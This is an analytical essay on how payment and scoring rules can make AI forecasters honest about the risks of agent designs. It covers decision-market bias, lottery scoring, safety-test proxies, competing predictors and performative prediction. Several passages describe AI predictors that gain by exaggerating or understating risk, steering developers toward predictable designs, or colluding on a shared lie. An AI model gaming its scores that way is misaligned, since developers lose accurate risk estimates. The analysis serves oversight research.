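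In his first reply to Dynomight in 2025, Hanson addressed the broad claim that decision markets reveal correlation and not causation. When Dynomight asked whether he thought prices would converge to the interventional probability, Hanson took no position on which kind of probability a decision requires. He said that traders and decision-makers should use the same kind, and that prices would settle on whichever kind won the most bets. This does not rebut Dynomight's central point, because the contracts pay according to what happens when the developer actually builds, so the conditional probability wins bets.

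### The coins on Manifold

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran real markets on the two coins, with the same chances as in Dynomight's example. Bailey added a rule that the true nature of coin B would be revealed 24 hours before trading closed. The coin with the higher price would then be flipped, and traders on the other would get their money back. The price of coin B soon rose to about 90%, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. Another user added derivative markets to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained.

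The price of B is easy to explain. Once its nature is public, traders will normally choose B only if it is always heads. If they never made a mistake, a contract on B would be worth the full $1. If they chose the wrong coin 10% of the time, it would be worth

(0.59 × 0.9) / (0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.1) ≈ $0.93.

Dynomight took the result as confirmation, but conceded that prices did reflect causation by the time the market closed. By then traders knew what B was, so the rule should have selected the better coin. Before the reveal, this procedure had an 83.6% chance of producing heads (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6), compared with 60% from always flipping A. But the prices could still mislead someone who looked at them a week early and concluded that B was the better coin to flip at once.

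AI developers commonly learn more about a design between the forecast and the decision. A developer may ask for forecasts when it first proposes a design, then run months of tests before deciding whether to release it. The set-up resembles these cases in its timing, although some Manifold users thought it too contrived to matter because real decisions rarely come with known odds and information that arrives on a schedule.

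Dynomight answered the point about closing prices with a second version. Each day the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, the market closes at once and the organizer flips the coin with the higher price. On a 2, the organizer reveals the nature of coin B. On any other number, nothing happens. The market is equally likely to close before the reveal as after it, and the bias now persists right up to an early close. Before the reveal, a contract on B is worth

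0.59 / (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5) ≈ $0.74,

assuming that the traders make no mistakes. That is more than the $0.60 for coin A, so if the market closes early, the organizer flips the worse coin.

A loss of one percentage point hardly matters, but the same rules can cause a much larger one. If coin B had only a 45% chance of being always heads, its contract would still be worth about $0.62, and the organizer would flip it ahead of a coin with a 60% chance of heads. The objection about bids that trigger the decision holds when traders hope to learn from each other, but not when, as here, the information will come from outside the market. A trader who pushes B above A knows that the bid may cause a bad flip, but the chance that the reveal comes first makes up for that risk.

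Hanson agreed that both versions produce heavily biased prices and that taking them at face value would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to new information arriving after the market sets a price but before someone makes the decision, and he advises avoiding that sequence. If the time of the decision is uncertain, the organizer can run a separate market just before each possible decision time, with coin A, coin B, and waiting as the options. No new information can then arrive between the price and the choice, so B should trade at its true value of $0.59. An AI developer could likewise compare building the design now, rejecting it, and waiting for another round of tests.

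Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, from January 2026, offers a different workaround, a second set of markets that predict what the conditional prices will be just before the decision. In its example, there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before an election, which would raise growth and help the Republicans win. The Democrats' policies would add three percentage points more to growth than the Republicans', with or without oil. Ordinary conditional prices show a gap of only about 1.4 points, while the second set of markets shows the full three. This works because everyone knows by election eve whether anyone has struck oil. It would not help with a developer's private tests, because prices just before the decision would still not reflect the results.

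In an experiment whose result was more favorable to Hanson's side, Manifold's traders played rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles. In each round, Tumbles fixed a move in advance, and the traders played whichever of the three options had the highest price. The traders won the best-of-seven match 4–3. But choosing at random would also win such a match half the time, so the result is weak evidence about whether prices measure the effects of decisions.

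Ford may have encountered the bias in practice. In the mid-2000s it ran internal prediction markets on whether customers would want particular car features if the company tested them. Features that traded at low or middling prices did much worse than those prices implied. One possible reason is that employees who disliked a feature assumed management would test it only if it had some merit they had missed. However, Ford apparently never showed some of the features to customers, which could also explain the poor results.

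### A bias that traders create themselves

Hanson's remedies address information that the decision-maker has but the market lacks. A more radical criticism of futarchy, published in January 2026, is that traders can produce the bias on their own, even when market prices alone determine the decision. Its main example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze statue of a bull, a monument to prosperity that would slightly reduce national welfare. If traders believe that the market would approve the statue only when the economy is strong, they will expect welfare to be higher if it is approved than if it is rejected, so the market will approve it.

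The same could happen with AI if the market measures something broader than one design's behavior. Suppose that a company asks for the chance of a serious AI incident anywhere in the industry next year, given that it builds a new agent and given that it does not. Security across the industry is equally likely to be strong or weak, with a 10% chance of an incident if it is strong and 50% if it is weak. Building the agent adds five percentage points to the risk in both cases. If traders believe that approval would make strong security 60% likely and rejection would make it 40% likely, the forecasts are:

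- if the company builds: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% + 5% = 31%;
- if it does not: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34%.

The prices favor building an agent that makes an incident more likely.

The critic argues that such beliefs would persist because they help traders. Someone with private news that security is weak would normally have to bet in both markets, and would have money tied up in the one that the organizer cancels. If everyone expects weak security to lead to rejection, that trader can put all the money into the rejection market. Traders would profit from their knowledge of the industry, while the company bore the losses from bad decisions. On this account, the bias is worst when information is scattered among many people, which is when a market should be most useful. Random choices would help only in proportion to how often they happened.

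The best reply starts from Overcoming Bias's condition that the two kinds of estimate differ only if the decision uses information that the prices lack. Suppose the market is about to close with building ahead, and a trader who has seen the prices still thinks strong and weak security equally likely. The trader learns nothing new from the coming approval, because the prices already show it. The chance of an incident if the company builds is therefore 35%, not 31%, and the trader can profit by betting on an incident. Others can do the same until the false advantage disappears.

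This reply seems right for a market with a clear closing time and traders who have enough money to correct it. It is weaker early in trading, when the final decision is still uncertain and approval would be real news, or if informed people hold back until the end. The critic has shown that a self-made bias is possible, but there is very little evidence from markets actually used to make decisions to show that it would be the normal result.

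### Asking a single predictor about an intervention

A developer that consults one AI predictor can avoid much of this by stating the intervention in the question, asking how likely serious harm is if the developer builds this design whatever the tests show. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, illustrates how much the wording matters. FutureSearch asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for the chance that AI would cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model's estimate was 62% if the United States legislated a pause on training frontier AI before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not.

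Opus 5 gave the pause legislation a 1.5% chance of passing and reasoned that only a severe shock could get it through Congress so quickly, so a world with a pause was probably one where something had already gone badly wrong. It did not think the pause itself would cause a disaster. Its forecast is a sensible answer to the conditional question, but a policymaker who read the two numbers as the effect of a pause would draw the wrong conclusion.

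FutureSearch instead tells the forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker, and to treat each choice as a separate hypothetical that includes other people's reactions. The company considers the answers causal only when a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. The second and third of these conditions serve much the same purpose as Hanson's advice to share inside information and fix the time of the decision. There is still little evidence that the method works. FutureSearch relies on reading the forecaster's reasoning, and the track record it cites is that of the underlying forecaster. It also says that it has not fixed the pause example.

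Wording a question well does not provide the right outcomes for scoring the answer. Suppose a predictor without access to the private tests correctly gives each of the 100 designs a 21% chance of causing harm if the developer built it regardless of the test results. The developer builds the 50 that pass, and the predictor's expected quadratic score on them is about 0.84. A predictor that ignored the wording and answered 5.8% would have an expected score of about 0.89. Training on those scores would favor the answer conditional on building, even though every question asked about an intervention.

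The developer can remove this conflict by giving the predictor the test results first. For a design that passed, the right answer is then 5.8% on either reading of the question, and the developer can check it against outcomes. For a design that failed, the right answer is about 36% on either reading, but the developer will not build the design, so there will be no outcome to check that answer against.

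## The case that better payment rules restore honesty

The surest way to check a forecast about a rejected design is to build that design anyway. Chen and colleagues showed that a developer who occasionally does this, and pays the predictor in the right way, can make honesty the predictor's best policy for every design. Other researchers have looked for payment rules that encourage some of that honesty without building anything dangerous. Most of these rules lead to a good choice of design, but they are much less successful at eliciting truthful forecasts about the designs the developer rejects.

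### Building rejected designs at random

Under this scheme, the predictor first gives a forecast for every design. The developer then picks one at random, giving every design some chance but putting most of the probability on the one that looks best. The developer builds the chosen design, scores the forecast for it with an ordinary proper scoring rule, and divides the score by the probability of picking that design.

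Suppose the two designs have lottery probabilities φ₁ and φ₂, and the predictor's forecasts have expected ordinary scores of S₁ if the developer builds the first and S₂ if it builds the second. The expected payment is

φ₁ × (S₁ / φ₁) + φ₂ × (S₂ / φ₂) = S₁ + S₂.

The probabilities cancel, so the predictor's expected total score is the same as if the developer built both designs and scored both forecasts. The predictor gains nothing by steering the developer's choice, and an error about either design lowers its expected score.

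Designs A and B from earlier have chances of 0.7 and 0.1 of being safe. If the developer gives the better-looking design a 99% chance of selection and the other 1%, an honest predictor expects a total of about −0.41 under the base-10 logarithmic rule. If the predictor understates A's safety as 0.05, B becomes the favorite, but A still has a 1% chance of selection. Dividing by that chance multiplies A's very bad score by 100, so the predictor's expected total falls to about −1.06. Without the division, the predictor would have done better by lying, even with the lottery, because the lie would have an expected score of about −0.15, against −0.26 for honesty.

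Chen and colleagues compare the developer to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect a question that the assistant rarely marks, unless it counts for correspondingly more when marked. The predictor only has to believe that every design has some chance of being deployed, so the developer can read the forecasts before setting the probabilities. Dividing payments by these probabilities also restores honesty in decision markets, at least for traders who consider only the payment for their current trade.

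The division also makes the scheme expensive. A quadratic score lies between −1 and 1, but the division widens that range to between −100 and 100 for a design with a 1% chance, and to between −1 million and 1 million for a design with a one-in-a-million chance. Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case loss has no limit if any option's probability can approach zero. A developer with a fixed budget must therefore set a minimum probability for each design. To find it, the developer divides the largest payment a forecast could earn under the original score by the budget. If that payment is $1,000 and the budget is $100,000, no design can have less than a 1% chance.

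Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, describe a version in which the organizer bears these losses. Traders buy contracts that pay more when an unlikely option wins the lottery. In their numerical example, a trader spends about $2.05 on contracts for two options and can't lose more than that. But if the first option wins after having only a 1% chance, and turns out as the trader expected, the organizer owes $200. The organizer can't cap its loss in advance, because traders may buy any number of contracts, but it could pay outside insurers to take over the risk.

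An AI predictor doesn't need money, but it may need a large number of outcomes to learn from. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that arbitrarily small probabilities of deploying a rejected design require arbitrarily large amounts of training data. If each decision gives the rejected design a 1% chance of being deployed, there is a 37% chance that a hundred decisions will produce no outcome for any rejected design.

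The main objection is that building rejected designs is dangerous. Suppose a rejected design has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and the developer builds such a design 1% of the time. This adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk of each decision. Over a hundred independent decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26%.

Odds of one in ten thousand would reduce that figure to about 0.3%, but the developer would then wait an average of ten thousand decisions for each outcome. Each draw would still carry a 30% chance of catastrophe, so every ten outcomes would include an average of three catastrophes.

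The predictor may also doubt that the developer would build whichever design the lottery selects. If the board would refuse to build a design that everyone expects to be dangerous, its real chance of being built is zero, and the predictor loses the incentive to be honest about it. Leaving dangerous designs out of the lottery doesn't help, because a single predictor could then avoid being scored on any design by calling it dangerous. The method makes sense for choosing between customer-service agents whose worst failure is a mistaken refund, but not for designs that could cause a catastrophe.

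### Forecasting a test result

The lottery is dangerous because the predictor's score depends on the harm. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, replace the harm with a proxy that the developer can observe whichever option it takes. In their example, a company is choosing between two product lines and has its own imperfect signal about how likely one of them is to succeed. It asks experts to forecast the signal, scores them against it, and then picks the product that looks best given all the information. *Elicitation for Aggregation* (2014) had already used a similar method, in a model where the person asking the question scores each report against her own independent sample.

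For an AI developer, the signal could be the result of a safety test that it runs on every design, including those it will reject. Suppose harmful designs fail the test 80% of the time and safe ones fail it 10% of the time. A predictor that gives a design a 30% chance of causing harm should forecast failure with probability

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%,

and the developer can work back from 31% to 30%. The test result arrives whether or not the developer builds the design, so an ordinary proper scoring rule makes honesty strictly best for every design. The developer can then choose the safest one every time, with no lottery.

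The developer must be able to verify the proxy, and the proxy must correlate with the harm. The predictor's score must also be independent of the decision, so the developer can't skip the test for designs with bad forecasts.

The developer also has to know how closely the test tracks harm. If harmful designs fail only 40% of the time, because many of them behave well under test, a predictor that knows this will forecast a 19% chance of failure. A developer that still assumes harmful designs fail 80% of the time will infer a 13% chance of harm, when the true figure is 30%. It will underestimate the danger by more than half, even though the predictor was honest and can expect a good score.

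Wang and Pfeiffer tested their scheme in a simulation with two options and signals that matched the truth two-thirds of the time. After around five million rounds, the simulated decision-maker chose as well as a statistical model with access to everyone's signals. But it had learned to interpret the forecasts by seeing whether its chosen options succeeded, and it chose partly at random while it learned. Wang and Pfeiffer point out that a decision-maker who already knows how the proxy relates to the outcome can skip the random choices. The developer of a dangerous agent has to get that knowledge without running millions of trials.

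A developer without a signal of its own could get one from other people. It could give one adviser a share of the profits in return for the adviser's signal, and ask everyone else to forecast that signal. Or it could use peer prediction, which doesn't require a real outcome. Two people report their signals separately and earn a reward for agreeing, but the reward is reduced if their record on earlier tasks suggests that they agree whatever they see. Both methods fail if the people who supply the signal collude with each other or with the forecasters. Two copies of one AI model might cause the same failure without colluding, since they could independently give the same wrong answer.

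A good proxy gives the developer an honest forecast about every rejected design. But the forecast is about the test result, so its value depends on how well safety tests track real harm.

### Selling shares in the outcome

A developer without an adequate proxy can stop asking about the rejected designs and ask only which design to build. Oesterheld and Conitzer characterized the payment rules that make an adviser honest about both which option is best and how good it is. Apart from some degenerate cases, these rules all amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project. Share prices rise with the number of shares the adviser buys and don't depend on which option the adviser recommends.

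Suppose each share pays $1 if the design is safe and nothing if it causes harm. The first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on up to $1 for the hundredth. An adviser who recommends a design with a 90% chance of being safe values each share at 90 cents and stops buying at 90 shares. Those shares cost $40.95 and pay $81 on average, for an expected profit of $40.05. An adviser who recommends a design with a 70% chance of being safe buys 70 shares and expects a profit of $24.15.

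The adviser therefore wants to recommend the safest design, and the number of shares shows how safe the adviser thinks it is. Othman and Sandholm's rule that pays for success is the same offer, except that shares are infinitely divisible and every payment is doubled.

The scheme also works for a developer that keeps its test results private. For each possible result, the adviser recommends a design and buys shares that pay only if that result occurs.

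The developer learns the expected benefit of the recommended design and little else. Suppose a release is worth 1 if it is harmless, 0.5 if it ends in a failure the developer can repair, and 0 if it ends in a failure the developer can't repair. Design E always ends in a repairable failure. Design F is harmless half the time and ends in an irreparable failure half the time. Both have an expected benefit of 0.5, so the developer can't distinguish them by expected benefit alone, though it would very much want to know which one it is getting.

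No payment rule can reward the adviser for saying which, without also distorting the recommendation:

- The adviser must earn more by recommending a better design, however small the improvement. Designs with equal expected benefits must therefore earn an honest adviser the same amount, *k*. If E earned more than F, the adviser would recommend E even over a slightly improved version of F.
- Now consider a report that gives each of the three results a one-third chance, which also implies a benefit of 0.5. Its expected payment changes in a straight line as the true probabilities move from E's to F's.
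- That payment equals *k* where the report is true, partway along the line. It can't exceed *k* anywhere on the line, or lying would pay.
- A straight line that reaches its highest point partway along must be flat. The report therefore earns *k* for E and for F too, and the adviser loses nothing by giving it in place of the truth.

Rewarding accuracy anyway would bring back the incentive to steer the developer towards the most predictable design.

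Chen and colleagues found an exception for decision-makers who, given two different but equally good prospects, would rather have either one than toss a coin between them. They can get an honest forecast of everything the recommended option might do. A developer that maximizes expected benefit doesn't mind the coin toss, so the exception covers it only when there are two possible outcomes.

Using several advisers brings further restrictions. None of them may profit if the project fails, so the developer can't let them sell shares short. This is awkward for safety work, because a critic who thinks a design is dangerous can't earn anything by betting against it. The developer also can't pay advisers according to how far their evidence changes its mind, so an adviser whose evidence overturns the decision may earn no more than one whose evidence makes no difference.

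The adviser's payment must also reflect the developer's losses as closely as its gains, which is hard to arrange when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose a safe launch earns the developer $1 million, a catastrophe costs it $1 billion, and the adviser receives a 0.1% share of either result. The adviser gains $1,000 or loses $1 million, and so favors a launch only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 0.1%, as the developer would. If the adviser has only $1,000 to lose, it favors a launch whenever that chance is below 50%.

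Hudson objects that developers may find it hard to specify what they value, and that an outcome could change those values or leave developers unable to report honestly.

### Scoring two predictors against each other

Hudson's own proposal gives the predictor no stake in whether the design succeeds. The developer consults at least two predictors and pays each one

its own score − the average score of the others,

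using any strictly proper rule that treats all outcomes alike, and counting only forecasts for the design it builds. The payments always add up to zero.

Once the developer has chosen a design, a predictor can't affect its rival's score, so it does best by forecasting that design honestly. Steering the developer towards a more predictable design would raise both scores equally and leave the difference between them at zero. In a comment on *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson adds that making the world less predictable is also pointless, because it hurts all the predictors equally.

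The developer also needs a rule for handling disagreements between predictors. In Hudson's main theorem, the developer takes the more favorable forecast for each design, then builds the design that looks best. The theorem shows that in every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports in which no predictor can gain by changing its own, the developer builds the best design and all the forecasts for that design are true.

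Designs A and B illustrate the proof, again with base-10 logarithmic scores. When false forecasts lead the developer to the wrong design, a predictor can gain by telling the truth. Suppose both predictors understate A's safety as 0.05, so that the developer builds B and each predictor expects zero. If one switched to the true figure of 0.7, the optimistic developer would build A, and that predictor would expect to beat its rival by 0.65. Now suppose both exaggerate B's safety as 0.9. If one switched to the true figure of 0.1, the developer would still build B, because the rival still forecasts 0.9, and the honest predictor would expect to win by 0.76.

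A pessimistic developer would lose this protection. One predictor could block A by calling it dangerous, and the other predictor could do nothing to get the claim tested.

Competition between predictors also determines what they should be paid when the developer builds nothing and their forecasts are cancelled. Two honest predictors each expect a payment of zero if the developer builds a design, so they should also receive zero if it builds nothing, whatever its threshold for building.

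In the earlier example, a company rejected eighty designs after forecasts that averaged a 40% chance of harm. If the true rate was only 5%, either predictor could have outscored its rival by reporting that rate and persuading the company to build. So in equilibrium, false alarms do not block acceptable designs. But if the true rate was 80%, neither predictor had this incentive to correct the forecasts, because the company would have rejected the designs anyway.

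A forecast for a rejected design does not affect the predictor's payment. If the forecast is bad enough, however, a rival could profit by overpraising the design until the developer builds it. This is the only check on such forecasts, and it barely constrains those for the most dangerous designs. Suppose the best design is 70% safe and the runner-up is 65% safe. To get the runner-up built, the rival must claim it is just over 70% safe, an error of 5 points. Under the quadratic rule, the rival profits only if the first predictor's error is larger, so the first predictor must keep its forecast for the runner-up between 60% and 70%. For a design that is 10% safe, the rival would have to exaggerate by 60 points, so the first predictor can forecast anything from 0 to 70% without giving the rival a way to profit.

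Hudson proves that honesty about every design becomes strictly best if the developer always builds a design the predictors disagree about. But then the slightest error in either forecast would make the choice random. A developer could build a design because one predictor gave it a 40% chance of causing harm and the other 41%.

A safer variant adds a lottery that randomly selects designs to build, but only from those the developer would be willing to build if it knew the truth. This makes honesty about those designs strictly best, without any chance of building a catastrophic one. A single predictor could keep an acceptable design out of the lottery by calling it dangerous, but a second, rival predictor would gain by correcting the lie.

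The developer can also find the best design without comparing them all one by one. It can split a hundred designs in half, ask for forecasts conditional on building something from each half, keep the better half and split again. This would take at most seven rounds.

### What competition takes for granted

The optimistic rule raises a safety concern. If one predictor calls a design 99% safe and the other calls it 60% safe, the developer has to act on the 99%, even though a careful developer would want to heed the warning. In theory, equally informed predictors never disagree like this in equilibrium about the design the developer builds, but real predictors will.

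Hudson accepts that a developer may be unwilling to discard half of its information. With two predictors, the developer can average their forecasts if it maximizes expected benefit. With three or more, averaging works only if the predictors can coordinate or the developer occasionally leaves one out at random.

A more serious limitation is that the theorems assume every predictor knows the true probabilities. Suppose both predictors know that design G is 90% safe. Design H is 85% safe, but one predictor wrongly believes the figure is 50%. The better-informed predictor can claim that H is just over 90% safe to get the developer to build it. Because its error is smaller than its rival's, it has an expected gain of 0.24 under the quadratic rule, even though the developer has built the worse design.

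Hudson considers this less of a worry if both predictors come from the same model, and has trained such pairs in a toy environment. But predictors from the same model also tend to share mistakes. If both miss the same flaw, each gets zero, and no one can detect the flaw from the scores.

Two predictors can't both raise their payments by colluding, because the payments add up to zero. But if they both want a particular design built for some other reason, they can tell the same lie and still get zero each, the same as if they had both been honest.

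*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* shows how to deal with such a motive in a single expert. In its example, a mayor must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can restore honesty with a payment that offsets what the forecaster would gain from each decision. To set the payment exactly, she has to know how much the forecaster wants the banquet. If she knows this only roughly, she can limit how far the forecaster will misreport but can't rule it out. A developer that doesn't know what its AI predictor wants has no basis for setting the payment.

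### Whether a simpler pair would do as well

In response to an early version of Hudson's proposal, Caspar Oesterheld questioned whether the two predictors need to compete and suggested dividing the work between them. One would recommend a design and receive a share of the benefit. The other would forecast what that design will do, under an ordinary proper scoring rule. The forecaster has no influence over the choice, so it has no reason to distort its forecast. This arrangement works even if the two predictors know different things.

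Hudson answered that the developer would have to specify its values to reward the recommender, and that anyone who could do so properly might as well train an AI to pursue those values directly. Oesterheld replied that the developer only has to judge the one outcome that occurs. Under Hudson's scheme it has to compare whole probability distributions, which is harder and gives the predictors more room to make a bad option look good. Hudson thought it safer for people to see those distributions before choosing, but Oesterheld pointed out that they could also do this when rewarding a single predictor based on the outcome.

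Oesterheld conceded that competition can serve preferences that expected benefit doesn't capture, but thought this unimportant. It matters more for AI, where a company might refuse any design with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, whatever the benefits. That rule doesn't maximize expected benefit, and neither do the preset thresholds that Lu and Bengio describe.

Oesterheld's arrangement also depends on the developer following the recommendation. If the developer reads the forecast and then cancels the launch, the forecaster has influenced the decision, and the developer must again decide what to pay for a forecast about a cancelled launch. The simpler pair seems better for choosing among tolerable designs, because it doesn't require equal knowledge. Competition suits a developer with a firm limit on risk, provided that its predictors are equally well informed.

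The table compares the payment rules for predictors that want only a high score.

| Payment rule | Does the developer choose the right design? | Is the forecast for a rejected design true? |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, with scores divided by probability | Usually, but it must sometimes build a worse one | Yes, if every design has a real chance |
| Forecasts of a safety test | Yes, if the test tracks harm and the developer knows how closely | True about the test, but not necessarily about the harm |
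| Shares in the outcome | Yes, if the developer measures the benefit correctly | The developer doesn't ask for one |
| One predictor to recommend, another to forecast | Yes, if it measures the benefit correctly and follows the recommendation | The developer doesn't ask for one |
| Two competing predictors | Yes, if both know the true probabilities | Only in ranking the design below the one built, or below the threshold |

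## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

A forecast can be performative, meaning that it affects the outcome it predicts, as when a warning leads a developer to fix an agent before releasing it. Payment rules for choosing between designs usually leave out this effect and treat each design's chance of harm as fixed. When forecasts are performative, an ordinary proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that an honest forecast has the best expected score, even if there is only one design and the developer always builds it.

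Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a published forecast can influence events and still be right. Such a self-consistent forecast always exists if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome.

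### The best score and the true number

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. In its opening example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A performatively optimal model has the lowest expected error, counting its own influence on events. A performatively stable model is the best one for the outcomes that follow from using it, so retraining it on those outcomes would not change it. For a single probability under a strictly proper scoring rule, "stable" means the same as self-consistent.

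A self-consistent forecast, one that matches the probability it produces, can have a higher expected error than a forecast that doesn't. In one case of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads if the forecaster announces 50%, and every 10 points added to the forecast add one point to that chance. A forecast of 72.2% is self-consistent, with an expected squared error of 0.2006. A forecast of 75% makes the chance of heads only 72.5%, but its expected squared error is slightly lower, at 0.2000. The higher forecast makes the coin a little more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the forecast's inaccuracy adds.

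Some events have several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. If the newspaper prints *p*, the chance of a run becomes

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

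The subtracted term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of those forecasts is true once the newspaper prints it.

| Printed forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

All three forecasts are exactly right, so accuracy is no basis for choosing which to publish. The quadratic score doesn't distinguish 10% from 90% either, though publishing 10% leaves the bank fairly safe and publishing 90% probably ruins it. If the AI's only goal is a high score, its best choice is to declare that a run is certain. An AI company could face a similar problem if a published estimate that its agent is easy to hijack attracted people who wanted to hijack it.

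The damage would not show up in a track record. If a newspaper printed a 60% chance of a run for each of a hundred such banks, about sixty would have runs and the newspaper would look perfectly calibrated, even though only about ten would have had runs if it had printed 10%. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can meet very demanding standards of calibration and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, while no model in the comparison has a larger expected error.

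### When exaggerating a warning pays

Forecasts of harm often work against themselves. Suppose a developer will release a design whatever the forecast, but will put more work into fixing it if the forecast is worse. If the predictor publishes *p*, the true risk becomes

*q* = 0.3 − 0.5*p*,

or zero if that is negative. The self-consistent forecast solves *p* = 0.3 − 0.5*p*, which gives 20%.

Under the quadratic rule, the expected score is

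1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*) − 2(*p* − *q*)².

The term 2*q*(1 − *q*) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and 2(*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for a false forecast. Normally the predictor can affect only the penalty, but here it can also affect *q*. Substituting 0.3 − 0.5*p* for *q* gives

0.4 + 2.2*p* − 4*p*².

This is highest where 2.2 − 8*p* = 0, so the best-scoring report is 27.5%. The true risk is then 16.25%, more than 11 points below the forecast. The predictor expects a score of 0.7025, compared with 0.68 for the self-consistent forecast. (A report of 60% or more would eliminate the risk, but it would be so far from the truth that it would score at most 0.28.)

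A small exaggeration improves the predictor's expected score because it makes the outcome more predictable and incurs only a tiny penalty for inaccuracy. If the predictor raises its report from 20% to 21%, the true risk falls to 19.5%. The 1.5-point gap between the report and the true risk worsens the score by 0.00045, but the more predictable outcome improves it by about 0.006, over ten times as much. The penalty grows with the square of the gap, and once the report reaches 27.5%, any further exaggeration would worsen the score more than it improved it.

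The exaggerated warning makes the agent safer, but it gives the developer the wrong number, and the incentive can also work in the opposite direction. Suppose the risk starts at 90% and again falls by half a point for each point in the forecast. The self-consistent forecast is 60%, but the best-scoring one is 57.5%, which leaves the true risk at 61.25%. Harm is now more likely than not, so the predictor scores better by understating the risk, which discourages fixes and keeps harm likely.

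Self-fulfilling forecasts create similar incentives. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an event whose probability moves part of the way towards whatever an expert announces. If the chance of harm starts at 20% and moves a fifth of the way towards the forecast, the expert gets the best expected score under the quadratic rule by reporting 10%, which lowers the chance to 18%. In this model, no strictly proper rule makes honest reporting the best strategy unless the initial probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

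Chan proposes paying the expert a fixed fee and auditing them, with an expected penalty that grows with the size of the misreport. The expert can then change their payoff only through the penalty, so honesty is best. But an auditor has to recognize a false forecast without knowing the true probability, and Chan leaves open how to impose a penalty on an algorithm.

### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

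The result for the 30% design is typical. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the way forecasts affect events is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring report has probability zero of being self-consistent, leaving aside reports that rule out an outcome entirely. Near a self-consistent forecast, a small misreport barely lowers the score, while the shift it causes in the outcome can nearly always raise the score by more. The exceptions are coincidences, such as a self-consistent forecast of exactly 50% under the quadratic rule.

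They also put a limit on the error. If *f*(*p*) is the true distribution of outcomes after a report *p*, then at the best-scoring report

‖*p* − *f*(*p*)‖ ≤ ‖*Df*(*p*)‖ × ‖*g*(*p*)‖ / *γ*.

The left side is the distance between the forecast and the truth. On the right, ‖*Df*(*p*)‖ is the forecast's influence, meaning how far the true probabilities move when the forecast changes slightly. The term ‖*g*(*p*)‖ is the gain from steering, or how quickly an honest forecaster's expected score rises as the outcome becomes more predictable. *γ* measures how sharply the expected score falls as the forecast moves away from the truth.

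For two outcomes and the quadratic rule, the limit is the influence multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. In the warning example, that is 0.5 × 22.5 points, or 11.25 points, which equals the gap between 27.5% and 16.25%. If the influence is less than 1, the report's distance from the self-consistent forecast is also limited. In the example, that limit is 22.5 points and the actual distance is 7.5 points.

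The team then simulated the quadratic rule to measure the errors. With two outcomes, the worst errors reached the theoretical limit whenever the influence was 0.5 or less. With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear reactions and found the best-scoring report for 948 of them (the others took too long to solve). The distance between forecast and truth averaged 0.10, with a median of about 0.076, and errors above 5–10% were common. The random reactions don't represent how real developers behave, so these figures don't measure how large the errors would be in practice, but they do show that large errors can occur without a carefully chosen example.

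If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the developer likes. The rule makes the stakes rise exponentially with the forecast, so that misreporting always loses many more points than steering the outcome can gain. With a steep enough rule, the best report in the warning example is 19.3% and the true risk is 20.3%. But a small misreport then loses about 4,000 times as many points when the true risk is 67% as when it is 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees such a small error has very uneven stakes. An AI trained on such a rule might learn to be accurate only where the stakes are high.

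With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. When the forecast's influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to that influence. Each forecast over three outcomes can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where points at which an honest forecaster expects the same score form curves. To keep the error small, misreporting must sharply lower the expected score in every direction, including along these curves, which forces them to bend tightly. Curves that bend this tightly are too short to cross the triangle, but some of them have to cross it. With two outcomes, the forecasts lie on a line, so the problem doesn't arise. A developer can therefore get an almost honest forecast of whether harm will occur, but not always of which kind of harm.

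The exponential rules do not remove the choice in the bank-run example either. They would lead the AI to print about 10% or about 90%, depending on the direction in which the stakes rise, so someone would have to decide in advance which outcome was better.

### When the warning stops the release

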